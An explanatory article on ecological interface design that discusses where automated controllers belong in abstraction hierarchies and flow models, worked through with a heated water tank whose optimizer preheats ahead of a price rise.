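# Representing automated controllers in ecological interface displays

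## Ecological interfaces and the missing controller

Ecological interface design (EID) is a method of designing displays for operators of complex industrial plants, such as power stations and chemical works. Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed it around 1990 from research on human-machine systems that began at Risø National Laboratory in Denmark in the 1960s. A conventional control room gives each sensor its own dial or number. An ecological display also shows how those readings should relate to each other, for example that a tank should be filling if more water enters than leaves, and it links the equipment to the purposes it serves. The word "ecological" comes from the psychologist James J. Gibson, who studied how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do.

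Nearly all such plants also have controllers, which are automatic systems that read measurements and set valves, heaters or the targets of other controllers. The first ecological displays showed the plant but not its controllers. This omission mattered little while a person chose the settings, but it matters more when a controller plans hours ahead, or when it learned its behaviour through training and no written description of that behaviour exists.

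### Events that nobody foresaw

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) divide plant events into three kinds. Familiar events occur often, and operators have the skills to handle them. Other events are rare, but designers anticipated them and provided a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller. Unanticipated events are unfamiliar to both operators and designers, so operators have to improvise. Vicente and Rasmussen regard these as the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems. They cite a Risø review of 29 serious cases in the nuclear industry and 100 accidents in air transport, which traced the errors involved to situations that designers had not anticipated or could not have anticipated.

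In this scheme, an automatic controller is one of the ways a designer prepares for a foreseen event. *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a later paper on concerns and misconceptions about the method, describes its original aim as helping operators with events that the designers of automated control systems did not anticipate. The method therefore took automation into account from the start, but as something whose gaps the operator would have to fill.

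The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant is the standard case. The operators judged the amount of water in the reactor's primary cooling loop by the level in one vessel, the pressurizer. This worked as long as the water in the loop stayed liquid. During the accident the water began to boil, and the level no longer tracked the amount of water. The operators kept relying on the level and concluded that the pressurizer held a great deal of water when it held mostly steam. In Vicente and Rasmussen's view, the display should have shown them directly that the water had reached its boiling point.

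Their general answer starts from what a fault is. When a plant works properly, its design and purpose determine certain relations between its variables, and a fault breaks at least one of them. To notice the break, an operator needs every variable in the relation. If one flow reading is missing, for example, the operator can't check whether the flows add up. Since nobody knows beforehand which relation will break, the display has to show all the relations that bear on the plant's goals. Designers can't cover them all by listing accident scenarios and asking what information each one requires, because the list contains only the scenarios somebody thought of.

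Conservation of mass holds even during a fault that is said to "break" it. If a pipe leaks, water leaves by a route that the display does not include. The measured inflow, outflow and level then stop agreeing, which is evidence of the leak.

Control engineers had used the same idea to write software that compares a plant with a model of it and diagnoses faults automatically. Vicente and Rasmussen leave detection, diagnosis and remedy to the operator, and aim only to supply the information. They concede that designers can show only the relations they understand, that measured balances never close exactly because sensors are noisy, and that some quantities have no sensor. A fault can also make a new property important. In *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1990) imagine someone tying a shoe by remote control, with fifteen meters showing the positions of the laces,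 the shoe and two robot arms. If a lace snaps, the useful thing to know is its tension, which none of the meters shows. They reply that the conservation laws and the means that designers built into the plant limit what can happen in any fault, so a display based on both should remain useful. That seems right for a leak or a blocked pipe, but less obviously so for a fault in something the conservation laws do not govern, such as a computer program.

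Ecological interface design bases the form of a display on Rasmussen's distinction between skills (practised movements), rules (learned responses to familiar cues) and knowledge (slow reasoning from an understanding of the plant). The display should support all three without making operators reason through what they could see at a glance.

### Five levels and a tank of hot water

Designers identify the relations that matter through a work domain analysis, which describes the controlled system independently of any particular task or event. This produces an abstraction hierarchy, a model of the plant at several levels, from its purposes down to its physical form. Industrial processes are usually modeled at five levels, and each level describes the same plant in different terms.

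In a small example plant, an electric heater warms a tank holding 1,000 kg of water. Cold water enters at 15 °C. At the outlet, a mixing valve blends tank water with cold water so that users receive 0.5 kg/s at 40 °C even when the tank is hotter. The plant resembles half of DURESS (Dual Reservoir System Simulation), the simulated process for which Vicente and Rasmussen designed their display. A DURESS operator uses six valves, two pumps and two heaters to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and another at 20 °C while meeting the demand for water from each.

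| Level | What it describes | The heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the plant is for, and limits on how it may serve that purpose | Deliver 0.5 kg/s at 40 °C without overflowing or boiling the tank |
| Abstract function | Flows and stores of mass and energy, under the laws of physics | Mass balance and energy balance |
| Generalized function | Standard engineering functions | Supplying, heating, storing and blending water |
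| Physical function | The components, their settings and connections | Supply valve, heater, tank, mixing valve |
| Physical form | Appearance and location | Size of the tank, position of the heater, pipe runs |

The labels for the levels vary. In *Work Domain Analysis*, Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan (2005) call the second level "values and priority measures" and use it for the criteria for measuring a system's progress towards its purposes. Their version suits organisations such as an office or an air force as well as equipment such as a boiler.

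Means-end links join neighbouring levels. If an item is treated as the "what", the items linked above it explain why it is there, and those linked below it show how the plant achieves it. Heating, for instance, exists because the energy balance needs a source to replace the energy that leaves with the delivered water, and the plant provides that heating with an electric heater. If the heater is the "what", heating becomes the "why". One item can have several links in either direction. The tank stores both water and energy, so a leak in it disturbs both balances and, through them, the flow and temperature that users want.

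Means-end links also narrow a search. In Vicente and Rasmussen's example of a television repair, a technician who has traced the fault to the power supply needs to check only the components linked to that function. In a hierarchy without these links, such as one that only divides a machine into assemblies and parts, the parts below a chosen item may not be the ones that serve the goal in question.

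Naikar and colleagues, following Vicente's later textbook, explain that the means-ends links connect purposes with the things that make them achievable, and do not describe anyone's actions. The hierarchy of a house includes a furnace and a fireplace as means to warmth, but leaves out the action of going down to the basement to light the fire. This keeps the model valid whatever happens, since a fireplace can provide warmth even on days when nobody lights it.

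### Drawing the balances

The tank's mass balance is

dM/dt = F − G,

where M is the mass of water in the tank, F the cold flow into it and G the flow from it to the mixing valve. With the tank at 40 °C, F and G are both 0.5 kg/s and M stays at 1,000 kg.

For the energy balance it is convenient to count energy from the supply temperature, so that incoming water carries none. The stored energy is then E = M c (T − 15), where T is the tank temperature in °C and c, the specific heat of water, is 4.18 kJ per kilogram per degree. At 40 °C the tank stores 104.5 MJ. Neglecting losses through the walls,

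dE/dt = Q − D,

where Q is the heater power and D is the rate at which the delivered water carries energy away. Demand removes 0.5 × 4.18 × 25 = 52.25 kW, so a heater running at 52.25 kW holds the temperature steady. D stays the same if the tank gets hotter than 40 °C, because the mixing valve then takes less water from the tank and more from the cold supply.

Temperature depends on both balances, since T = 15 + E/(Mc). If 100 kg of extra cold water enters the tank, the same 104.5 MJ spreads through 1,100 kg and the temperature drops to 37.7 °C, even though the heater has no fault. Heating, however, does not change the mass. DURESS has the same one-way coupling, so an operator does best to settle the amount of water first and the temperature second. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an earlier experiment with a similar plant in which most subjects learned this after 12 trials. They expected people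 to learn it faster from a display that makes the coupling visible.

Their display draws each balance as a box. A bar along the top shows input, a bar along the bottom shows output, and a mark on the side shows the amount stored. A line joins the ends of the two bars. It is vertical when input equals output and otherwise leans, with a slope that shows how fast the stored amount is changing. Vicente and Rasmussen compare the figure to a funnel, whose contents must be going down if the bottom is wider than the top. The energy box works the same way, with the top bar in two shades, one for heat that arrives with the water and one for heat from the heater.

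A diagonal line between the boxes gets steeper as the amount of stored water increases. A horizontal line runs from the energy mark to the diagonal, and a vertical line drops from there to a temperature scale. With more water, the same energy therefore corresponds to a lower temperature. The operator can see how energy and the amount of water determine the temperature, T, without having to remember the equation.

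When the heated tank is running steadily, such a display would show two upright funnels, one with 0.5 kg/s at both top and bottom and the other with 52.25 kW at both. The temperature line would come down at 40 °C.

### A rising temperature

Three kinds of controller might run the heater. A setpoint controller, such as a thermostat, compares the measured temperature with a target temperature, the setpoint, and adjusts the power to reduce the difference. A model predictive controller uses a mathematical model of the tank to compute the best series of heater powers over the coming hours, applies the first, and recomputes when new measurements arrive. A learned optimizer follows a policy, a rule for turning measurements into actions, that has been trained (for example by reinforcement learning) to score well on an objective such as a low electricity bill.

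Suppose that a predictive or learned optimizer controls the heater, and that the price of electricity will rise in about twenty minutes. The optimizer raises the power to 72.25 kW. Demand still removes 52.25 kW, so the other 20 kW heats the water in the tank. Warming 1,000 kg of water from 40 to 45 °C takes 20.9 MJ, or 5.8 kWh, so the tank reaches 45 °C after 1,045 seconds, about 17.4 minutes. Once the price rises, the optimizer could switch the heater off for 6 minutes and 40 seconds, or run it at 32.25 kW for 17.4 minutes, before the tank was back at 40 °C. Users would not notice the change because of the mixing valve.

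The operator sees the temperature climbing by nearly 0.3 °C a minute. If a thermostat were controlling the tank with a setting of 40 °C, a temperature of 43 °C and rising would be a sign of trouble, but here everything may be working.

An ecological display gives the operator much of the explanation. Vicente and Rasmussen describe how to trace an unexpected temperature change in DURESS, and their steps apply here. The diagonal has not moved, so the amount of water is not the cause. In the energy box, the bottom bar still stands at 52.25 kW, so demand is not the cause either. The top bar has widened to 72.25 kW, all of it from the heater. If demand had instead fallen to 0.31 kg/s with the heater still at 52.25 kW, the temperature would have climbed at the same rate. The energy box lets the operator tell these two cases apart at a glance, which a thermometer alone would not.

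There the trail stops. A heater switch stuck at high power would produce the same picture. So would an optimizer with a wrong price forecast, or one whose clock is an hour out. The energy going in, less the energy going out, equals the rise in store in every one of these cases, so an operator who looks for a violated balance will not find one. (Controllers can also hide real faults, for instance by topping up a leaking tank.)

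In this plant, the operator can tolerate the uncertainty for a while. If the heater were stuck and no safety cut-out acted, the water would take about three and a half hours to heat from 40 °C to boiling, so the operator could wait to see whether the power dropped at 45 °C. A faster plant with smaller margins would not allow that. However, an operator who always cuts the power at 43 °C to be safe loses much of the saving the optimizer was meant to provide.

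The means-end links do not supply the missing reason. Traced upward from the heater, they show that the heater is there to heat water, that the plant heats water to keep its energy in balance, and that it keeps its energy in balance to deliver water at 40 °C. This accounts for 52.25 kW of the heater's power but not the other 20 kW. The links show why the plant has a heater, but the operator wants to know why the heater is at this power now. That is a question about an action, and the hierarchy leaves actions out on purpose.

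The abstraction hierarchy also leaves out whoever controls the system. In the words of Vicente and Rasmussen, "no control trajectory, or even controlling agent is explicitly represented in the hierarchy". They had a good reason for this omission. When the display prescribes no course of action, operators can choose whatever means they prefer, including ones the designer never considered, and they will need that freedom in an unforeseen event. The omission also causes no problem in DURESS, because the operator sets the heater by dragging a pointer along a scale on the screen and so already knows why the setting changed.

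Vicente and Rasmussen knew that real plants differ from DURESS in this respect. They list heavy automation among the marks of complex systems and note that automatic loops do the regulating most of the time. They also note that nobody had yet dealt comprehensively with how manual control interacts with the design of automatic controllers. They sketch one way to combine the two, in which an operator could give a command at any level of the hierarchy, such as a change in an energy flow, and a control algorithm would calculate the component settings. In that sketch, the reason for an action still comes from the operator, whereas when an optimizer preheats a tank, the reason comes from the automation.

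It is normal for a controller's target to change. *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) describes driving and flying as nested control loops. The slow outer loops plan the journey, and the setpoints of the fast inner loops change continually as it proceeds. The tank's optimizer could work the same way, by moving the setpoint of an ordinary thermostat from 40 to 45 °C. If the display showed that setpoint, the operator would at least know that the heater was following an instruction, but not the reason for it.

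For a long time, published work domain analyses left out automated components. One reason was Vicente's 1999 textbook, which defines the work domain independently of any particular worker or automation. Naikar and colleagues report that some analysts took this as advice to exclude control systems altogether, but they think Vicente meant to exclude only the behaviour of those systems. Later analysts have tried several ways of modelling the controller. For example, a Delft thesis, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, first separates the automation from the work domain and then examines how the two interact.

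The optimizer also changes what kind of system the operator faces. Rasmussen placed work systems on a scale from causal to intentional. The laws of nature make a causal system's behaviour predictable, while predicting an intentional system requires knowing people's objectives, rules and conventions. The tank alone is close to the causal end. Once the optimizer is connected, the heater's power depends on a tariff and on somebody's decision about what to minimize. The operator can still use physics to predict how the temperature will respond to the heater, but needs to know the controller's objective to predict the heater's power, or to tell while the temperature is still rising whether the rise is planned or a fault. The question is whether a display built on the plant's physics can show that objective.

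## Where the controller goes in the functional model

A designer has to decide where a controller belongs in the model behind a display before the display can show the controller's objective. Analysts have put controllers among the plant's components, in a separate hierarchy beside the plant's, or outside the hierarchy, in the same position as the operator. The choice determines what an operator can learn by following the model's links, and how much of the model goes out of date when someone updates the controller's software.

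### A component inside the plant

The simplest option is to treat the controller as equipment. For the heated tank, a thermostat and its temperature sensor would join the valves, heater and tank at the level of physical function. One level up, "regulating temperature" would join supplying, heating, storing and blending water as a generalized function. Links would run from the sensor and thermostat to "regulating temperature", and from there to the energy balance.

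An operator can then see what the controller depends on. If the sensor sticks at 30 °C, the thermostat will keep the heater on however hot the water gets, and the operator can follow the links from the faulty sensor to the energy balance it will upset. Pilots lacked this kind of information when a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 crashed near Amsterdam in February 2009. The aircraft's left radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, had failed. According to the Dutch Safety Board, the crew had no information about how the altimeter affected the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The word "RETARD" was the only cockpit indication of the autothrottle's incorrect mode.

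Matthijs Amelink opens his 2010 thesis, *Ecological Automation Design, Extending Work Domain Analysis*, with this accident. He reads Vicente's definition of the work domain as leaving out all automation, which he finds unrealistic for modern vehicles. The designer of a car's cruise control, for instance, builds on an engine whose fuel a computer already manages. Amelink calls such automation "fixed" and counts it as part of the work domain, and he excludes only automation that is still being designed. By this test, the tank's thermostat goes into the hierarchy once an engineer starts designing an optimizer to adjust its setpoint.

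His most detailed example is the Total Energy Control System (TECS), an autopilot that the engineer Lambregts developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s and that NASA tested on a modified Boeing 737. An aircraft has energy in its height and in its speed:

E = mgh + ½mV²,

where m is its mass, g the acceleration due to gravity, h its height and V its speed. Dividing the rate of change of E by mgV gives

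γ + V̇/g = (T − D)/(mg),

where γ is the angle of climb in radians, V̇ the acceleration, T the engine thrust and D the drag. The throttle therefore controls how fast the aircraft gains energy, while the elevator, a control surface on the tail, divides the gain between height and speed. A 3° climb at constant speed needs the same excess thrust as level flight with an acceleration of about 0.5 m/s². Older autopilots ignored this coupling. They used the throttle to hold speed and the elevator to hold the flight path, in two separate loops, so a command to climb slowed the aircraft down before the throttle responded. TECS computes both commands together.

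Amelink drew the aircraft and TECS in a single hierarchy, with safety, production and efficiency at the top, the energy principle among the abstract functions and the autopilot's control diagrams among the generalized functions. The links in the hierarchy explain features of the design. For example, when a steep climb takes the throttle to its limit, TECS stops following the commanded path and uses the elevator to hold the speed, a response that is linked to safety in the hierarchy. The autopilot fits in well because Lambregts designed it around energy, which is already in the aircraft's hierarchy. The tank's optimizer would fit less well, because electricity prices do not appear in a balance of mass or energy.

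A more recent analysis, Zhang and Lintern's *Work Domain Modeling of Human-Automation Interaction for In-Vehicle Automation* (2024), puts the human among the components as well. It describes urban driving on five levels: physical resources, technical functions such as detecting lanes, driving functions such as lane following, values (safety, productivity and efficiency), and the purpose of personal mobility. In the model of an ordinary car, the driver is a physical resource with sensors, actuators and a capacity to process information. In a partly automated car, which steers and controls its speed while the driver supervises, an automation module with its own sensors, actuators and processor takes over some of the driver's links. The model also gains a mode selector and the technical function of detecting the automation's state. In a highly automated car, which needs no supervision under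 specified conditions, the driver only chooses the destination and any stops on the way.

The strategy of adding automation to an existing model comes from Li and Burns (2017), in *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination*. They added a layer to the abstraction hierarchy of an automated financial trading system to show which functions belong to the trader and which to the automation.

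Comparing the three driving models shows what the automation fails to support. Zhang and Lintern found nothing in the partly automated car that supports productivity, often meaning multitasking, because the driver has to keep watching the road. A review of more than 40 surveys had listed productivity as a benefit of automated vehicles. In the highly automated car, the links to safety looked sound until Zhang and Lintern traced two accidents through the model and marked those links as questionable. In one of the accidents, a truck reversed slowly into an autonomous shuttle that had stopped behind it. Zhang and Lintern warn against generalizing from so few accidents.

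The example of the partly automated car also shows some weaknesses of treating a controller as a component. The model no longer holds in all circumstances, because the diagram of the partly automated car applies only while the automation is on. When the driver switches it off, the diagram of the ordinary car applies again. The links also do not capture differences in software. In a Tesla, lane following disengages when the driver moves the steering wheel, whereas in a Cadillac it stays engaged if the driver takes over briefly. Both cars need much the same boxes and links, but a driver who has learned one car's behaviour may be surprised by the other's.

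A modeller can limit the redrawing by including what the controller can measure and adjust, but not its logic. This agrees with Naikar and colleagues' view that Vicente meant to exclude only the behaviour of control systems. The tank's model then needs no change when an update alters how the thermostat calculates heater power. It must be changed if an update gives the thermostat control of the supply valve, because the controller can then overflow the tank. Without the controller's logic, however, the model does not explain the extra 20 kW.

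Another weakness is double counting, because means-end links do not show whether a function needs all of its means or only one. Zhang and Lintern also traced four Tesla crashes in which the sensors failed to detect the danger and the driver was not paying attention. The detection software required the car's camera and radar to agree, so a failure of either was enough to miss an obstacle. On a hierarchy, however, the two look like alternative ways to detect it. The tank's model has a similar problem. A thermostat cannot warm the tank without a heater, but heating and regulating temperature both appear as means to the energy balance, as if either would be enough.

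The hardest problem is that a controller chooses how to use the other components. When the tank is at 45 °C, the heat for the delivered water can come from the heater or from the store, and the optimizer decides which. The optimizer keeps the water hot by using the heater and the tank, so they are its means. But the heater relies on the optimizer to run at the right power, so the optimizer is also a means for the heater, and the links form a circle. Amelink reviews Morten Lind's criticisms of the abstraction hierarchy, including that it can't represent such circles and comes with no warning to analysts to avoid them. Amelink found a natural tendency to draw feedback across the levels, and advises against it.

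Lind also complains that analysts get little guidance on where to find the knowledge for a hierarchy or on which level each item belongs. Another complaint is that "function" can mean either the role people give to a thing, like the value of a coin, or what the thing is able to do, like a pump's ability to move water. For a controller, the two can differ. The thermostat's role is to keep the water at 40 °C, but its ability is to switch the heater according to a reading. If the sensor is faulty, the thermostat keeps switching the heater this way while the water overheats.

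### A hierarchy of its own

In *On the Representation of Automation Using a Work Domain Analysis*, Mazaeva and Bisantz (2007) modelled a camera and its automated components as separate systems, each at the levels of an abstraction hierarchy. The automation therefore has its own purposes and functions, and links show which of its parts serve them. For example, the camera's purpose is to take a picture, and the lens serves it by forming an image. The purpose of autofocus is to make the subject sharp, which it does by measuring sharpness and moving the lens with a motor.

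The tank's predictive controller could have a hierarchy like this:

| Level | The tank's predictive controller |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | Keep water available at 40 °C for a low electricity bill |
| Abstract function | Flow of information from measurements and prices to commands; cost of heating now against heating later |
| Generalized function | Measuring, forecasting, planning, commanding |
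| Physical function | Temperature sensor, price feed, clock, computer, heater power unit |
| Physical form | Position of the sensor, cabinet and cables |

With this model, operators can look for a fault in the controller the same way they look for one in the plant. For example, a controller clock that is an hour off does not show up in the plant's balances. In the controller's hierarchy, the clock is a means to forecasting, and forecasting is a means to planning, so a display could show the controller's time and its next expected price change beside the actual ones.

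Mazaeva and Bisantz compared their hierarchies with the decision ladder, the more usual way of modelling automation. Rasmussen devised the ladder to analyze human decisions, and it maps the steps from detecting a state to acting. One leg goes up from an alert, through observation, to a diagnosis of the plant's state. The top of the ladder covers considering the likely consequences and choosing a goal. The other leg goes down through a target and a task to a procedure and its execution. Shortcuts connect the legs where a habit or a rule makes the upper steps unnecessary.

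On the decision ladder, a thermostat always takes the same shortcut from a temperature reading to a heater command. The predictive controller instead goes through the steps at the top of the ladder. It receives notice of the price rise, reads a tank temperature of 40 °C, compares the cost of heating now and later, chooses a target of 45 °C and sets the heater to 72.25 kW. If the operator has to approve any target above 42 °C, the approval also appears on the ladder, between choosing the target and setting the heater.

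Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that the two models provide different information. The ladder shows how a task gets done, with the automation's actions interleaved with the user's. The hierarchy shows which parts of the automation do the controlling and how they support its purposes, which an analysis of control tasks alone would not normally reveal. That is plausible for the tank too, since the ladder includes the step of comparing costs but not the clock on which that step depends. But comparing the models can't show that either leads to a better display. A designer can also use both, as Li and Burns did when they added their layer for the trader and the automation to the decision ladder as well as to the hierarchy.

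According to Amelink, Lind thinks that describing an industrial process properly takes at least two closely coupled hierarchies, one for the process and one for its control, and that drawing them requires first identifying where the process ends and the control system begins. Lind's own notation, multilevel flow modeling, describes control loops as functions. The unit that regulates the power of the tank's heater could belong to either hierarchy. If it appears in both, an operator may count it twice or, after a failure, look for it in the wrong place. Separating the hierarchies does break the circle described above, because the optimizer's choice between heater and store belongs to one model and the heater's contribution to the energy balance belongs to the other. However, the operator then has to move between the two models to connect the choice with the contribution.

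A separate hierarchy also requires the analyst to name the controller's internal functions. In the predictive controller, forecasting and planning can be separate pieces of software. A learned optimizer may turn measurements into heater power through a single trained network, with no part that corresponds to forecasting. The analyst could still draw a box labeled "forecasting" because the heater comes on before the price rises, but an operator would have no forecast to check. The lower levels of the hierarchy remain useful even for a learned controller, because the sensors, clock and power unit are still real components.

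Amelink extended the idea of separate hierarchies to stacks of controllers. His single diagram of TECS had become cluttered, and emphasizing the energy principles obscured other principles of the design. He therefore gave each control problem its own abstraction hierarchy and ordered the problems by what he calls control sophistication. For SmartUAV, a system that controls several small unmanned aircraft from a laptop, the levels run from flight through flight control and navigation up to joint missions. What the automation achieves at one level becomes a resource at the next. For the tank, the levels from bottom to top would be heating water, holding a temperature and deciding when to buy electricity. Amelink reports that the analysis helped him understand where SmartUAV's complexity came from, though it did not in itself make the system less complex to design.

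### An agent that shares the operator's picture

Amelink's main proposal is to take the automation under design out of the work domain. The operator, the automation and the work domain are then separate, with an interface between each pair. He proposes treating these interfaces as a single "shared domain representation", a description of the limits the work domain places on action. The automation works within these limits, and the operator uses the same limits to understand, predict and check what it does.

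Amelink illustrates the idea with an example from Herbert Simon. An ant's path across a beach looks complicated, but most of the complication comes from the beach. An observer who knows where the ant is going and can see the surface of the sand can understand the path without knowing anything about how the ant works inside.

For the tank, the equivalent of the beach must include the price of electricity as well as the two balances and the limits on overflowing and boiling. Amelink distinguishes the system, which is the part under control, from the work domain, which also includes whatever is relevant in its surroundings. The price is outside the tank but part of the work domain, so a display could show the price over the next few hours in a strip above the energy box. An operator would see that the price will rise in twenty minutes and that the tank has room for more heat. If the operator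 also knows that the optimizer was built to save money, the extra 20 kW makes sense.

The controller selects among the means in the hierarchy but is not one of them, so the links do not form a loop. The explanation works equally well for a predictive controller and a learned one, and designers do not have to redraw the functional model when one replaces the other.

However, Amelink assumes that the automation functions properly and sets aside errors in its design or implementation. The shared picture shows what a sound optimizer would do, but the operator at 43 °C does not know whether this one is sound. The operator can still use the picture to predict that the power will fall once the price has risen, and then check whether it does. Proper functioning is a strong assumption for a learned optimizer, because nobody may have confirmed that training produced the intended behaviour.

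Two of Amelink's cases show what sharing could look like. He analyzed TECS, and he helped design a display for pilots who fly an approach by hand. The display shows the same exchange of energy between height and speed, so a pilot watching TECS through such a display would reason with the quantities the autopilot calculates with. This remains hypothetical. Amelink did not find it feasible to evaluate his principles experimentally, and offers a theoretical case instead.

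The operator and the automated controller can lack the same information. Automated lane following depends on clear lane markings, and Zhang and Lintern point out that when snow hides the markings from the sensors, it generally hides them from the driver too. Handing control back to the driver does not make the markings visible. The road may also be icy, and drivers who have not been steering may not have felt the change in how the car handles.

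A display can also show something that the controller can't sense. Suppose that the tank's display shows planned demand, and that demand will double to 1 kg/s in half an hour. Holding the tank at 40 °C will then take 104.5 kW. The optimizer has no access to the plan and is adding heat only in response to the price, but an operator who sees both the plan and the extra heating concludes that it is preparing for the demand. If the optimizer returns to 52.25 kW, the tank's temperature will drop below 40 °C, initially by 0.75 °C a minute, and the mixing valve can't make up for water that is too cold. The display would need to mark which of its quantities the controller receives.

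It would also need to mark the limits the controller imposes. Amelink recommends keeping such limits to a minimum and making the rest visible and understandable. If a programmer has capped the tank at 45 °C, the operator should be able to tell this cap from the boiling point, since a person can lift only the cap.

Placing the controller beside the operator raises the question of who does what. *Integrated System Design*, a paper on extending the family of methods that includes work domain analysis, advises against settling on a few schemes for dividing the work, because these would cover only anticipated events. It recommends identifying which demands the automation and the people can each handle, whatever the situation. In the tank, the operator and the optimizer can both set the heater, but the operator may be the only one who can close the supply valve, in which case a leak will always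 need a person.

The operator and the controller also have to communicate, and research on shared control of vehicles suggests at which levels. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* treats the human and the automation as two agents and notes that existing models describe both with the same set of levels. The two can communicate at the level of action through forces on the steering wheel, or at the level of decisions through a tablet. The tank's operator could likewise act at the first level by changing the heater power, or at the second by giving the optimizer a new target. However, a diagram that gives both agents the same levels may show some that the controller lacks. A thermostat has no level of decisions, and a learned optimizer need not have one.

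Designers can build the levels in from the start. *Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) presents AI agents that play collaborative games and divide their work into subtasks that human players also recognize. The paper suggests that communicating about subtasks is much easier than communicating about single actions, but acknowledges that the structure takes extra engineering effort. A tank optimizer built this way would choose among "preheat", "hold" and "coast", and the display could show the choice. But a hierarchy of tasks covers only what its designers anticipated, a limitation that work domain analysis was meant to avoid.

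Researchers have begun to apply work domain analysis to teams of people and robots. In *Shared Design Principles in Human-Robot Systems*, Karantinakis and Athanassiou carried out separate analyses for industrial assembly, construction and agriculture, each with several people and several robots. They included the robots in the models and identified the main points of interaction between the parts of each system, as a basis for design guidelines. Other authors have proposed hierarchies for the operations of AI agents themselves.

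### Choosing by the operator's question

Since each placement supports a different kind of reasoning, a designer can choose by asking what the operator will want to know.

| The operator's question | Place for the controller | On the heated tank |
|---|---|---|
| If this part fails, what else is affected? | Inside the plant's hierarchy | A stuck sensor misleads the thermostat and upsets the energy balance |
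| Is the controller itself working? | In its own hierarchy | A wrong clock spoils the forecast |
| Why is it doing this, and what will it do next? | Outside, acting on a shared picture | A price rise is coming and the tank has room for heat |

If the question is whose turn it is to act, none of the placements answers it and the designer needs a decision ladder.

A controller's place in the model can depend on the question being asked, and so can a person's. Amelink's last case is sailboat racing, which has no automation. He found that the crew's performance had to be part of the work domain, because tactics and strategy depend on how well the crew handles the boat. A tactician planning the next leg takes the crew's speed in a turn as given, much as the tank's optimizer relies on the thermostat to reach its setpoint. A coach would have to examine how the crew makes the turn.

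When the tank is at 43 °C, the operator wants to know why, so the display should first show the optimizer outside the plant, next to the price and the room left in the tank. If the price rises and the power stays at 72.25 kW, the operator needs to know whether the controller or the heater has failed. The operator should then be able to open the controller's own hierarchy from the heater on the screen and compare the commanded power with the power the heater is drawing. The heater needs the same name and symbol in both views so that nobody mistakes it for two heaters.

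## Describing a control loop as a set of functions

A designer who models the plant and its controller separately still has to show how the two connect. Multilevel flow modeling (MFM) includes this connection by treating control as a function, just as it does storing or transporting water. Morten Lind of the Technical University of Denmark began developing the notation in the late 1970s and wrote one of the early papers on it with Rasmussen. He later criticized Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy, partly because it has trouble representing controllers.

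### A missing definition of control

Analysts had tried to modify the abstraction hierarchy to fit automatic loops. In *Means and ends of control* (2004), Lind argues that such modifications cannot work, because means-end analysis in general has no proper definition of control. A means-end link can connect the tank's heater to heating, and heating to the energy balance, but it can't show that a thermostat acts on the heater to control the temperature.

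Lind proposes defining control as a relation between two systems that gives each a role. A thermostat is the controller in relation to the heater, but it becomes the controlled system when an optimizer changes its setpoint. This definition leads to the two coupled hierarchies already mentioned, and Lind expects that analyzing the relations between them will resolve the problem with controllers.

His earlier paper *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* (2003) argues more broadly that the levels and the links between them are vaguely defined, and that analysts should not commit themselves to a fixed number of levels. Lind accepts that making the hierarchy more precise will reduce the range of work domains it can describe. MFM has this limitation, since it suits a boiler, whose operation consists of flows of water and energy, much better than an office or an air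 force.

Control engineering has the opposite gap, because its equations describe how a loop behaves but not what the loop is for. According to *Control functions in MFM* (Lind, 2011), engineers who claim to read the purpose from a piping and instrumentation diagram (a drawing of the plant's pipes, valves and sensors) actually infer it from their knowledge of the design problem, which makes the purpose hard to check or to pass on to operators. Operators most need to know the purpose when the automation fails and they have to find another way to do its job.

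### Flows and four kinds of control

MFM describes a plant as flows of mass and energy. *An introduction to multilevel flow modeling* (Lind, 2011) defines the functions that make up a flow. A source supplies mass or energy without limit, as the cold water main does for the heated tank, and a sink absorbs it without limit, as the users do. A transport moves mass or energy from one place to another, and a storage accumulates it. In a balance, the total flow in equals the total flow out. The mixing valve is a balance. When the tank is at 45 °C, the valve combines 0.417 kg/s from the tank with 0.083 kg/s of cold water to deliver 0.5 kg/s. A barrier prevents a flow, as insulation does for heat.

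Analysts join functions that handle the same kind of flow into a flow structure, then connect the structures by means-end relations. Lind's introductory example is a water mill with three structures, for water, energy and grain. The water is a means of supplying energy to the wheel, and the energy is a means of moving and grinding the grain. If the miller opens the sluice gate, software can use these relations to infer that more water will supply more energy and produce more flour. The number of levels depends on the plant.

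In a 2005 report, *Modeling goals and functions of control and safety systems*, Lind acknowledges that control was harder to model than mass and energy. He based his model of control on the work of the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright, who defined an action by three states: the state before it, the state after it, and the state that would have existed without it. If each state is either p or not p, there are four ways to intervene, and each corresponds to a control function.

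| Control function | What it does | Before, after, and without the action | On the heated tank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer | Produces p | not p; p; not p | Warm a cold tank to 40 °C |
| Regulate | Maintains p | p; p; not p | Hold the tank at 40 °C |
| Trip | Destroys p | p; not p; p | Cut the heater's power when the water is too hot |
| Suppress | Keeps p from arising | not p; not p; p | Stop the heater from starting in an empty tank |

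Lind's 2011 introduction to MFM calls the last function "suppress", while Lind's paper on control functions from the same year also calls it "interlocking", the usual engineering term.

An ordinary trend display doesn't show what the state would be without the controller's action. A flat line at 40 °C looks the same whether a thermostat is holding the temperature or nothing is disturbing it. Without the heater, the tank's temperature would start to fall by 0.75 °C a minute, but the operator can't see from the line that the thermostat is preventing this.

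Logically, two functions would be enough, because destroying p is the same physical action as producing not p. Lind keeps all four because they express different intentions. For example, p could be "the tank is above 60 °C", and a controller could switch off the heater until the tank cools. The controller may be returning the tank to its normal temperature, in which case the operator can raise the setpoint again if there is a reason to. If a safety cut-out switched off the heater because the tank was dangerously hot, the operator should find out why it overheated before restarting the heater.

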